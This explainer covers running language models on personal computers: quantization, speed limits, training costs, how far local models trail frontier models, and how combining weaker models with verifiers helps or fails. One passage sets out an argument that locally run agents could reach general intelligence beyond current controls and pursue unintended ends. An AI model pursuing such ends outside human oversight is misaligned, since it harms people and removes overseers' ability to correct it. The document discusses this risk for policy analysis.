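# Language models that run on a personal computer and the risk from advanced AI

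## Running a language model on a personal computer

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people use one through a website or an app, while the model runs in a data centre that its developer owns or rents. Since 2023, people have also been able to run some models on their own computers. Several companies publish their models as files that anyone can download, and some are small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card and no internet connection. These models have become a subject in the debate about advanced AI because most proposals for controlling the technology apply to companies and data centres, and such controls may not affect a copy on a personal computer.

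A model reads and writes in tokens, which are pieces of words. *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting* (Bartlett, 2026) puts one token at roughly three quarters of a word. To choose the next token, software turns the text so far into numbers and combines them with a fixed set of other numbers through a very long series of multiplications and additions. These fixed numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and "27B" in a model's name means that it has 27 billion of them. Training sets the weights, and running the finished model to get output, which is called inference, doesn't change them. The weights are, for practical purposes, the model, because anyone who has the file and some free software to do the arithmetic has everything needed to use it.

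An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights, run them and modify them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026 as a free download under the permissive MIT licence. It also sold access to the model through its own servers, at an off-peak price of $0.15 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.60 per million tokens of output (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*). Customers who use the servers send text and get text back, and DeepSeek can read their text, refuse some requests, change the model at any time or close their accounts. It can do none of this to someone running a downloaded copy, who can also train the model further, for instance to stop it refusing requests. Frontier models, the most capable at any given date, are usually available only through their developers' servers.

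A local model is an open-weight model that runs at a usable speed on one personal computer. A current example is Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released on 14 August 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use. 智东西's *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, described it as a model for household graphics cards. Qwen3.8-27B takes little skill to set up. According to the download page for Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF*, a compressed version of the model, one command installs the software and a second downloads the model and opens a chat page for it in the browser.

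### Fitting the model into memory

A graphics card has fast memory separate from the computer's ordinary memory, and a model runs best when that memory holds all its parameters. Developers commonly use 16 bits, or two bytes, for each parameter. At that precision, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB. Nvidia's flagship gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB according to Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page, so the model does not fit.

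Quantization gets round this by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software rounds every parameter to the nearest of 16 levels, and usually gives each small block of parameters its own scale so that the levels fall where they are most useful. The sum is then

27 billion parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 13.5 GB.

The real file is somewhat bigger, about 17 GB according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. This is partly because the model has 27.78 billion parameters (alokrm, 2026, *Deploying Qwen3.8-27B*), and partly because a "4-bit" file averages more than 4 bits per parameter. The scales take up space, and the software keeps the more sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. *Best home rig for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next*, a page from RigBase, a site that collects measurements on home hardware, uses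 an average of 4.89 bits per parameter for one common 4-bit format. At that average, 27.78 billion parameters take up about 17 GB.

Memory needs at other precisions appear in Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* guide, and the gap between the label and the file is widest at the bottom of the range:

| Bits per parameter (label) | Plain sum for 27 billion | Memory needed, by Unsloth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 GB | 7–8 GB |
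| 2 | 6.8 GB | 9–11 GB |
| 3 | 10.1 GB | 12–14 GB |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 16–19 GB |
| 6 | 20.3 GB | 23–26 GB |
| 8 | 27 GB | 31 GB |
| 16 | 54 GB | 56 GB |

Rounding lowers a model's quality, and the loss grows as fewer bits are kept. One measure of this loss is how often the compressed model and the original agree on the most likely next token. For a 1-bit version of DeepSeek's much larger V4.1-Flash, Unsloth's guide *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives 88.2%, so the two differ at about one token in eight. Many of those differences will be harmless, such as one synonym for another, but a task of several thousand tokens leaves many chances for a harmful one.

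Besides its weights, the model stores intermediate results for every token of the text in progress, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text each time it adds a word. This working memory grows with the length of the text, and Qwen3.8-27B can take in about 262,000 tokens, or nearly 200,000 words. A 17 GB file of weights leaves about 15 GB free on an RTX 5090 and 7 GB on the 24 GB cards that many enthusiasts own. According to alokrm, the model's two main practical difficulties are this limited memory and the time it spends reasoning before it answers.

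### What limits the speed

A model like Qwen3.8-27B uses all its parameters to produce each token, so the graphics card must move all the weights from its memory to its processor once per token. The maximum speed in tokens per second is therefore the memory bandwidth, in bytes per second, divided by the bytes read per token. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* review lists the card's bandwidth as 1.792 TB per second. At 13.5 GB per token, the maximum is about 133 tokens per second. For the actual 17 GB file, it is about 105 tokens, or close to 80 words, per second, which is far faster than anybody reads.

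Arithmetic is hardly a constraint. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a 27B model needs about 54 billion operations per token, or 5.7 trillion a second at 105 tokens per second. The card's peak for the relevant kind of arithmetic is 209.5 trillion operations a second, according to HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*, so more than 97% of that capacity goes unused.

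Measurements fit this explanation. On an RTX 3090, an older card with 24 GB of memory, Bartlett measured a 27B model writing about 44 tokens per second and reading a 4,100-token prompt at 1,540 tokens per second, 35 times as fast. The model has to write tokens one at a time because each depends on the one before. When it reads, the whole prompt is available from the start, so the card can use each weight it loads from memory for hundreds of tokens before loading the next.

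The ceiling limits how often the card can read through the weights, but each read can produce more than one token. In multi-token prediction, a small extra part of the model predicts several tokens ahead, and the full model then checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. A card can also serve several conversations at once, using each weight it reads for all of them, until the working memory fills up. This second method matters for anyone who wants many copies of a model to work together on one machine.

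A graphics card that writes 44 tokens per second produces 3.8 million tokens in 24 hours. DeepSeek would charge about $2.30 off-peak for that much output from a much larger model. Saving money is therefore a weak reason to run a model at home compared with privacy and control, at least for someone who has one conversation going at a time.

### Large models on one card

Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. Its designers split much of the network into separate blocks, called experts, and add a small router that picks a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the router picks 6 of 384 experts, and one more is always in use, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* page. The main network has 552 billion parameters, but only 8 billion are active for each token the model reads and 16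 billion for each token it writes, according to Helix's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash explained*. The computer must still store the whole model somewhere, since the next token may need different experts. But it moves far fewer bytes per token, so the model can run much faster than its size suggests.

Small models that use only some of their parameters for each token make cheap hardware more useful. Alibaba's Qwen 4 35B-A3B, from 3 December 2026, has about 3 billion active parameters (the "A3B"). InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* measured it at about 127 tokens per second on an RTX 3090, nearly three times the speed of the smaller dense model, and at 34 on an RTX 3060 with only 12 GB of memory. The model includes an 11.5 GB lookup table that can be kept in ordinary memory or even on a solid-state drive, because each token needs only a little of it. Qwen3.8 Flash-Next is a mid-sized model with 180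 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. At 4 bits it needs 110 GB, more than any gaming card holds, but RigBase lists it at 68.8 tokens per second on a computer with AMD's Strix Halo chip, whose processor and graphics share 128 GB of memory.

*Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (Axel Labs, early December 2026) describes running the whole of DeepSeek's model, 552 billion parameters plus a lookup table of 196 billion, with a single 24 GB gaming card. The weights take up 510.3 GB, so nearly all of them had to stay in the computer's ordinary memory, where the program occupied 468 GiB. The model wrote 6,862 tokens at an average of 78.76 per second when asked to draw an animated pelican on a bicycle. It averaged 42.81 per second on 18 shorter writing and coding requests, about the speed of a 27B dense model on an RTX 3090. A likely reason the drawing went faster is that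 DeepSeek's model also guesses tokens ahead, and drawing code is repetitive and easy to guess. A dense model of this size would be far slower, because it would have to move all 510 GB for each token. Even at the bandwidth of an RTX 5090, that would allow only three or four tokens per second, and ordinary memory is several times slower.

The model's weak point was how slowly it read long inputs. When Axel Labs gave it an engineering log of 127,993 tokens and asked for three values hidden in it, the model found all three but took 197 seconds to produce the first word of its answer. People who use the model for long documents, or for agents that keep rereading their own records, would notice the delay.

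It is debatable whether this machine counts as a personal computer. Its graphics card was ordinary, but its processor, an AMD EPYC 9534, is made for servers, and the machine had more than seven times the 64 GB of memory in the desktop that Tom's Hardware uses to test local models. The "unmodified" model already averages about five and a half bits per parameter, because DeepSeek itself publishes the experts at 4 bits and most of the rest at 8. The report comes from the company that makes the software. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026), a Japanese summary, points out that Axel Labs has published neither the program's code nor figures for the machine's price and power use, so other people cannot yet repeat the run.

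Smaller versions of the same model run on less expensive hardware, but their quality is lower. According to Unsloth, the smallest 1-bit version fits on a machine with 128 GB of memory if the lookup table stays on the drive, and the version with 88.2% agreement needs about 140 GB. The hardware used to run language models ranges from a 12 GB card to half a terabyte of server memory, with no clear line between models that fit on one computer and models that don't. Most home computers are near the bottom of that range, so test results for DeepSeek's model are weak evidence of what the owner of a typical gaming computer can do.

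### Training is another matter

Everything so far concerns running a finished model. Making one is a different order of task. A common rule of thumb puts training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), at

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Two of the six are the multiplication and addition that inference also needs. The other four go on working out how to adjust each parameter in the light of the model's errors. Take a model of 27 billion parameters and assume 36 trillion tokens of training text. This is an assumption, not a figure for Qwen3.8-27B, but it is of the right order: DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion, according to the Chinese outlet 量子位's *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了*. Then

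6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An RTX 5090 running continuously at its peak of 209.5 trillion operations per second would need about 880 years to do this training. Less precise 8-bit arithmetic could in theory halve that time, but real training runs stay well below peak speed, which would lengthen it. The training also would not fit in the card's memory, because ordinary methods need several times as much memory as the weights alone. Ten thousand such cards running at peak speed would need about a month. Training on this scale requires a data centre, which is why some laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate.

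Adjusting an existing model takes much less computation. By the same rule, further training of a 27B model on 10 million tokens, roughly 75 long novels, takes 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a little over two hours at the card's peak, though fitting the work into 32 GB requires some memory-saving techniques. A person at home therefore cannot create a model like Qwen3.8-27B and depends on a well-funded organisation to publish one. After that, the person can run it for years and change how it behaves in an evening or two.

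### LLaMA reaches the laptop

This first happened publicly in early 2023. In February, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied and agreed to its terms. Within days, someone had put the weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server from which to remove them. Guzman (2023) reported that March, in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, that Meta said it would continue sharing its research despite the leak.

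At first LLaMA needed a powerful computer. One early downloader, quoted in gHacks' *Brace for impact*, needed about 22 GB of graphics memory to load the smallest model. About a week later, on 10 March, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program to run LLaMA on a MacBook with 4-bit quantization, which cut the 7B model to 4 GB and the 13B model to just under 8 GB. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, had both running on a laptop by the next morning. In Meta's own paper, the 13B model outperformed GPT-3, OpenAI's 175B model of 2020, on most benchmarks, and Willison had expected to wait some years before he could run a model of that class at home. Over the following two days other people ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, at ten seconds per token, and on a phone at 26 seconds per token. At the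 Raspberry Pi's speed a 100-word reply takes over twenty minutes, so these devices, unlike the laptop, were too slow for practical use.

At the time, people mostly feared crime and nuisance. gHacks warned of spam and phishing messages written for each victim. Willison listed romance scams, fake news and automated radicalization, and observed that companies like OpenAI had provided thin protection by controlling how people used their models, and that this protection was now gone. In June, the two leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, raised similar concerns in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. They gave the example that ChatGPT declined to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. The senators granted that open models help research and competition, but objected that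 "centralized AI models can be more effectively updated and controlled" once abuse comes to light, while a model already in circulation stays available to bad actors permanently.

Normal Tech's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* doubted that a wave of disinformation would follow. Willison dismissed the larger fear, that a machine would escape human control, writing that the model on the laptop was "not an AGI that's going to break free and take over the world". That was plainly right about a 13B model in March 2023, but it doesn't address what happens as models improve and people build things with them.

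### The argument

In *Thoughts on AI safety*, Willison (2023) guessed that any model able to summarise text well could also use tools such as search and a calculator, so a laptop might be enough to run a very capable assistant. A model can use tools through a scaffold, an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and a memory, and passes results from one call to the next. When a model in a scaffold pursues a task by taking actions over many steps, it is called an agent. A scaffold can run many agents, built on one model or several, and can include a verifier that checks whether answers are right, such as a test suite for computer code.

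Put together with the worries of 2023, this gives an argument about local models and the most serious risks from AI. People tend to make parts of it more often than the whole. Set out in full it goes like this, with "general intelligence" (AGI) standing for the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people can do:

1. Local models are capable. They trail the frontier models, but not by so much that they can be ignored.
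2. Combining them adds much. Many calls to weaker models, with tools, memory and verifiers, can do what one call to a weak model cannot.
3. Enough combination gives general intelligence, and gives it on hardware that people own.
4. Such systems could do great harm, whether because somebody directs them to or because they pursue ends that nobody intended.
5. Present controls miss them, because those controls act on laboratories, data centres and companies that run models for customers.
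6. Therefore society must restrict the spread of such models early, before the weights are out, or else prepare to live with it.

Someone can reject the third premise and still have reason to worry about the fourth and fifth, because fraud doesn't require general intelligence. The senators, for example, argued directly from capable models to harm and missing controls. The third premise is also ambiguous in a way that matters a good deal for policy, since "hardware that people own" could mean one gaming computer, a rack of servers in a garage, or ten thousand home machines linked over the internet.

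## How far models on one computer trail the leading ones

The first premise of the argument is that local models are too capable to ignore, and test scores mostly support it. On broad collections of tests, the best local models of 2025 and 2026 did about as well as frontier models had roughly six to twelve months earlier. These scores probably overstate the local models' ability, though. Open-weight models as a group do worse on tests that developers cannot see in advance, and the best-documented local model does badly on long tasks.

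### Lag and gap

Capability lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and a local or open-weight model reaching it. It is easy to confuse with the gap in ability between the two on a given day. If the frontier advances at a steady pace, the two are related by

gap = pace of frontier progress × lag.

A government or security team can use the time lag to estimate how long it has before home users can run something like today's best model. The gap in capability at a given time matters for other questions, such as whether a defender with a frontier model would beat an attacker with a local one.

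Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In September 2026 it reported that the leading models' scores had risen by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 points a year since. Reasoning models work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, and OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. A ten-month lag now amounts to a gap of nearly 12 points, up from 5 at the old pace.

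Epoch's data include several models small enough for one gaming card. Setting the best of them at three dates against Epoch's trend line for the frontier gives these figures:

| Model | Released | ECI | Frontier trend that day | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 | 131.2 | 8.8 | about 16 months |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | 150.0 | 13.2 | about 11 months |
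| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | 159.8 | 14.8 | about 12 months |

Over those two years the lag got shorter while the gap grew by two thirds. The individual rows are rough, because each score could be off by several points, but whether local models seem to be catching up still depends on which measure is used.

Models also fall behind quickly at this pace. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* page covers a model of the same size that Alibaba runs on its own servers. That model ranked 28th of 165 on its release in February 2026 and has since dropped to 106th of 248.

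### Two estimates of the lag

Epoch AI made its only direct estimate of the gap for home hardware in August 2025, in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*. It first worked out the largest model that a top gaming card could hold at 4 bits per parameter, with room for 8,000 tokens of text. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then drew one trend line through the best models within that limit and another through the frontier models, and measured the average gap between the lines in months.

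| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions across many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest on LM Arena, the only measure without an answer key. This fits Epoch's caveat that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than benchmarks suggest, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. However, local models were gaining faster on LM Arena, at 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

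The hardware assumptions were also generous. Epoch noted that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which would take up 15 GiB of working memory rather than the 6.6 GiB assumed in the study. By the same arithmetic, that would reduce the largest model an RTX 5090 could run from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion, although some techniques reduce the memory needed. The scores came from leaderboards, independent testers and developers, who generally don't test the 4-bit copies that people run at home.

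Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) gives a second figure, four months, for open-weight models of any size. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The time since that date averaged four months. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher than the earlier model, the average rose to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of frontier progress at 14 points a year. Four months is therefore at the low end of the estimates these data support.

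The two estimates are about different machines. Most of the models behind the four-month figure are far too large for a gaming graphics card, so that figure is the lag for a company or government with a rack of servers, not for a home computer. The estimates also use different tests and methods, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much further behind small models are because of their size.

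The newer figures also cover open-weight models of any size, and the lags are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities (October 2026) and about 7 months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture (September 2026).

### A 27B model scores 52

Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, which combines the results of a fixed set of tests that the company Artificial Analysis runs on every major model. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It was also one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. The result seemed to show that size hardly mattered any more. A month earlier, on a nearly identical version of the index,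 Artificial Analysis (2026) had counted only six laboratories with a model above 50.

The leading models were still well ahead of those that run on one computer. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 and Claude Opus 5 at 63. The strongest downloadable models scored between the two groups. GLM-5.3, which came out on the same day as Qwen3.8-27B, scored 60 according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

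In early September, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index because the best models had nearly reached the top score on it. It added harder tasks and put more weight on private test sets "to prevent gaming". After further changes, Qwen3.8-27B scores 20 on version 5.0.2 of the index. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 50, apparently on the same version, according to its Artificial Analysis page. Stronger frontier models have appeared since, so Qwen3.8-27B trails the current leaders by even more.

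The drop from 52 to 20 doesn't mean the model got worse. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of models with their index scores, warns that scores from different versions of the index can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. For example, Artificial Analysis scored Qwen3.5 27B at 42 in April but its successor, Qwen3.6 27B, at only 38 in August.

What the new version does show is where the older tests had hidden a difference. Artificial Analysis publishes Qwen3.8-27B's results on both older and newer editions of several tests:

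| Kind of task | Older edition | Newer edition |
|---|---|---|
| Work at a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench) | 79.8% | 5.6% |
| Changes to real software projects (FrontierCode) | 34.2% | 14.9% |
| Expert exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 33.9% | 15.3% |

The model scores 90.5% on GPQA Diamond, while the best frontier model in Epoch's data from August 2025 scored 87%. By that test alone, the lag is under a year. But nearly every strong model now scores around 90% on it, so its scores no longer distinguish them, and an index built partly on such tests makes the gap between leaders and followers look smaller. When the index switched to harder tests, Fable 5.1 lost about a quarter of its score and Qwen3.8-27B lost more than 60%.

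Larger open-weight models fell too, so small size can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro was one point above Qwen3.8-27B in August. On an intermediate version of the index, Artificial Analysis gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 36 and the two leaders 53.

Qwen3.8-27B still does well for its size. It scored 20, while the median for open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters is 11. Newer releases have not clearly surpassed it. Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, also scored 20 when Artificial Analysis tested it in November. Artificial Analysis now directs readers to Alibaba's newer and much faster Qwen 4 35B-A3B. Its speed may matter more than its score, given how Qwen3.8-27B gets its results.

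### The price in time

Much of Qwen3.8-27B's score comes from reasoning at great length. It scores 20 on the current index at its highest reasoning setting (the default), 18 at medium, 16 at low, and 10 with reasoning off.

Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, ran the 17 GB version of the model on a high-end laptop and a small desktop machine. When asked to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the model took 21 minutes to produce 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of drawing code. The result was the best pelican Willison had got from a local model. With reasoning off, the job took just over two minutes, but the bicycle frame was the wrong shape. Willison also asked for a small web tool that draws labelled boxes on photographs. The model got it right at the first attempt with reasoning on, but put the boxes in the wrong place with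 reasoning off.

The waits are much longer on the harder tasks in the current index. Artificial Analysis gives an average of 28.8 minutes per task on Alibaba's servers, nearly twice the median for models of similar size. At the servers' 64 tokens per second, that comes to about 110,000 tokens per task. Willison's machines generated 15 to 30 tokens per second, so they would need one to two hours for the same output. Pedal Assist Coding, a site about programming with AI, reports that the model took 15 to 20 times as long on a Mac Studio as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet did on some jobs.

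Slow answers are a nuisance for a hobbyist, but they matter less to the argument about risk, since a patient person can leave a machine running overnight. However, the model that scored 52 had no limit on the number of tokens it could use. An owner who limits the reasoning to get answers in a reasonable time has a weaker model than the one that was tested.

### Public and private tests

Developers can download the questions and answers of a public benchmark. Some of the questions may end up in a model's training data by accident, and a developer can also keep adjusting a model until its score on the benchmark goes up. Both are impossible, or at least harder, when the organisation that runs the test keeps the questions private.

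One way to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones (those whose weights are not public) is to measure the time between a closed model first passing a given benchmark score and an open-weight model passing the same score. In 2026, this lag was roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and roughly eight to ten months on eight private ones. On both sets, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

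Some of that difference may have other causes. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party companies, where a faulty set-up can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Some of the "private" tests were also partly exposed, and closed laboratories had more access to the exposed material, which would lengthen the measured lag. Epoch still lists weaker results on private benchmarks as a reason why its four-month estimate may be too short. It also gives a second reason, which is that leading laboratories do not always release their best models, so the true frontier is further ahead than the public one.

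All of this evidence covers open-weight models of any size. If private tests also doubled the lag for local models, the seven months that Epoch found on GPQA Diamond would become more than a year. This is an extrapolation, but a plausible one, because Epoch warns that small models are the most likely to be tuned for tests.

People who use Qwen3.8-27B disagree about whether its benchmark scores reflect its ability. In *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*, a discussion anana_ opened on the forum Hacker News, one developer described a private test of planning, web research and coding. The model did so well that the developer would have used it daily if it were faster. Another user wrote that it was nowhere close to the other models with similar scores, though both could be right about their own work.

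### Why small models catch up

One reason is that developers now train small models on far more text than they used to. A well-known 2022 study called Chinchilla estimated the best balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, for a fixed amount of training compute. A developer who wants a model that takes little compute to run can go well past that balance, using extra computation in training to get more out of each parameter. By August 2025, according to Epoch AI, recent models used about 20 times as much data per parameter as the 2022 ratio.

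Distillation also improves small models. A developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so the smaller model learns from worked answers it could not have produced itself. Epoch's data include something close to a controlled comparison. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, from September 2024, scored 47% on GPQA Diamond. Four months later, DeepSeek released a model of the same size and family, trained on the outputs of its much larger R1, that scored 62%. On the Artificial Analysis index of the time, the score rose from 26 to 41. Because R1 was a reasoning model, the smaller model also learned to reason at length, so the gain came from both the worked answers and the longer reasoning.

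Distillation requires a stronger model for the small one to learn from. This helps explain why small models trail the leading ones, and it gives some reason to doubt that small models would keep improving at the same rate if the leading models stopped improving.

Training has also become more efficient. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and scores 126 on the ECI. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, took 5.5 × 10²³ operations and scores 137. So after 29 months a developer could train a better model with 38 times less compute, a reduction by a factor of about 4.6 a year. This is only one pair of models, and part of the improvement comes from reasoning, which shifts some of the computation from training to use. Still, it shows how a model that would once have needed a data centre to run can end up on a home computer.

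### What a small file leaves out

Factual recall is harder to fit into a small model than some other abilities, because facts take up space and a 17 GB file can hold only so many. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, Qwen3.8-27B answers 17.3% of the questions correctly. When it lacked the right answer, it often declined to answer, and it gave a wrong answer about 29% of the time. According to anana_, it recalls slightly fewer facts than its predecessor despite its much higher overall score, which could mean that Alibaba gave up some stored knowledge in exchange for skill at tasks. A model with web search can look many things up, so this weakness is minor for some uses. Search helps less when the model lacks the background knowledge needed to search for the right thing.

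Reliability over long tasks is the more serious shortfall. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6 27B scores 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 88.6%. Qwen therefore fails on twice as many problems as Opus (22.8% against 11.4%), though enthusiasts had described it as only 12% behind. The gap widens when a project depends on solving several such problems in a row. With five problems, the chance of getting every one right is 55% for Opus (0.886⁵) and 27% for Qwen (0.772⁵). With ten, the chances are 30% and 8%. The chance of success on a real project can be higher, since a model can notice a mistake and go back, or lower, because an early mistake may spoil everything built on it.

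Ellis runs a small company that makes server software, and had been using local Qwen models there on a workstation graphics card. According to Ellis, their worst trait was a tendency to fall into infinite loops and invent facts, especially when compressed to fit a consumer card. A user in the Hacker News discussion saw a milder version of this problem with Qwen3.8-27B. The 4-bit version reached roughly the same quality as the 8-bit one, but made more mistakes along the way and needed two to three times as much reasoning to recover from them. These are individual reports on particular set-ups, and Ellis's concerns an earlier model, but they describe the compressed copies that home users run.

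Ellis also doubted that the benchmark was a good guide to performance on the company's own code. SWE-bench Verified draws its problems from Python projects, most of which do one thing at a time, while the company writes systems in Go with many parts running at once. The card still paid for itself within two or three months on work that suited it. Claude and OpenAI's Codex still did most of the company's programming, and Ellis would not let the local model work unsupervised.

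## What combining weaker models can achieve

The second premise is that many calls to weaker models, organised by a scaffold, can do what a single call can't. This can hold for tasks where a weak model sometimes gets the right answer and there is a reliable way to recognise it. Combining calls helps much less when the models have to judge their own work, and it can't help when none of them ever finds the answer.

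There are four main ways to combine models. A scaffold can have a model attempt the same problem many times, take a vote among several answers, split a task into small steps, or give agents different roles in a team. Real systems often mix these methods.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

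1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one correct answer. But on average only two or three of the 50 answers will be right, so a person or a program has to identify them. A test suite could do this for code, and a proof checker could do it for formal mathematical proofs.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real bug reports and requests from software projects, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was too big for a home computer, but the smaller Llama 3 8B could run on one, and with enough attempts it solved more competitive programming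 and formal proof problems than GPT-4o did with one attempt.

The formula greatly overestimates success when it is applied to the average score on a whole test. If DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had had a 15.9% chance of solving every issue, it would have solved 82% of them in ten attempts and practically all in 250. But 44% remained unsolved after 250 attempts, because the chance differs from issue to issue and is close to zero for many. If the chance is one in 10,000, the probability that at least one of 250 attempts succeeds is only 2.5%. Sometimes the chance is too small to measure. The Pythia models, an older open-weight family with up to 12 billion parameters, solved none of a set of programming contest problems after 10,000 attempts at each.

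*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) repeated the exercise on command-line tasks with two current 9B models, which are small enough to run on most gaming graphics cards. On the easier of two test sets, Tmax-9B solved 55.1% of tasks with one attempt and 84.0% with 32, compared with 72.8% for a single attempt by the 753B open-weight model GLM-5.2. On the harder set, Terminal-Bench 2.1, 32 attempts raised Tmax-9B's score from 31.5% to 61.8%, about level with one attempt by GLM-5.2 (62.3%). The best systems on that benchmark's leaderboard reach 87.4%, well above GLM-5.2.

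Those scores count a task as solved if any of the 32 attempts passed the task's own tests. Outside a benchmark there may be no such tests, and then a model has to pick the attempt that looks best. Suvarna and colleagues measured how well models do this by giving each of them the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B:

| Who picks the attempt | Easier set | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% |
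| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| The task's own tests | 85.0% | 56.2% |

When Qwen3.5-9B picks from its own attempts, it gets less than a third of the possible gain on the easier set and about two fifths on the harder one, and it still scores far below a single attempt by GLM-5.2. On one task, it succeeded in only one of 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. Small models are therefore worse at both producing good work and recognising it, and making more attempts doesn't fix that.

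### When the tests are poor

Most verifiers also make mistakes. Tests for a program check some inputs and not others, so a wrong program can pass. Say a model writes a correct program with probability p, and a wrong one that passes anyway with probability f. If the scaffold keeps trying until something passes, the probability that the result is correct is

p ÷ (p + f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so if p and f are both 5%, half of the accepted programs are wrong however long the scaffold runs. If a stronger model is right on its first attempt more often than p ÷ (p + f), the weaker one can't match it by making more attempts.

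Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, checked how often this happens. They ran short programs that had passed the standard tests of two coding benchmarks against much larger hidden sets of tests. Weaker models' programs failed the hidden tests more often, and several of the models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The problems that need many attempts are also the hard ones, where a wrong program is more likely to pass the standard tests before a correct one does. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for the weakest models it could be zero.

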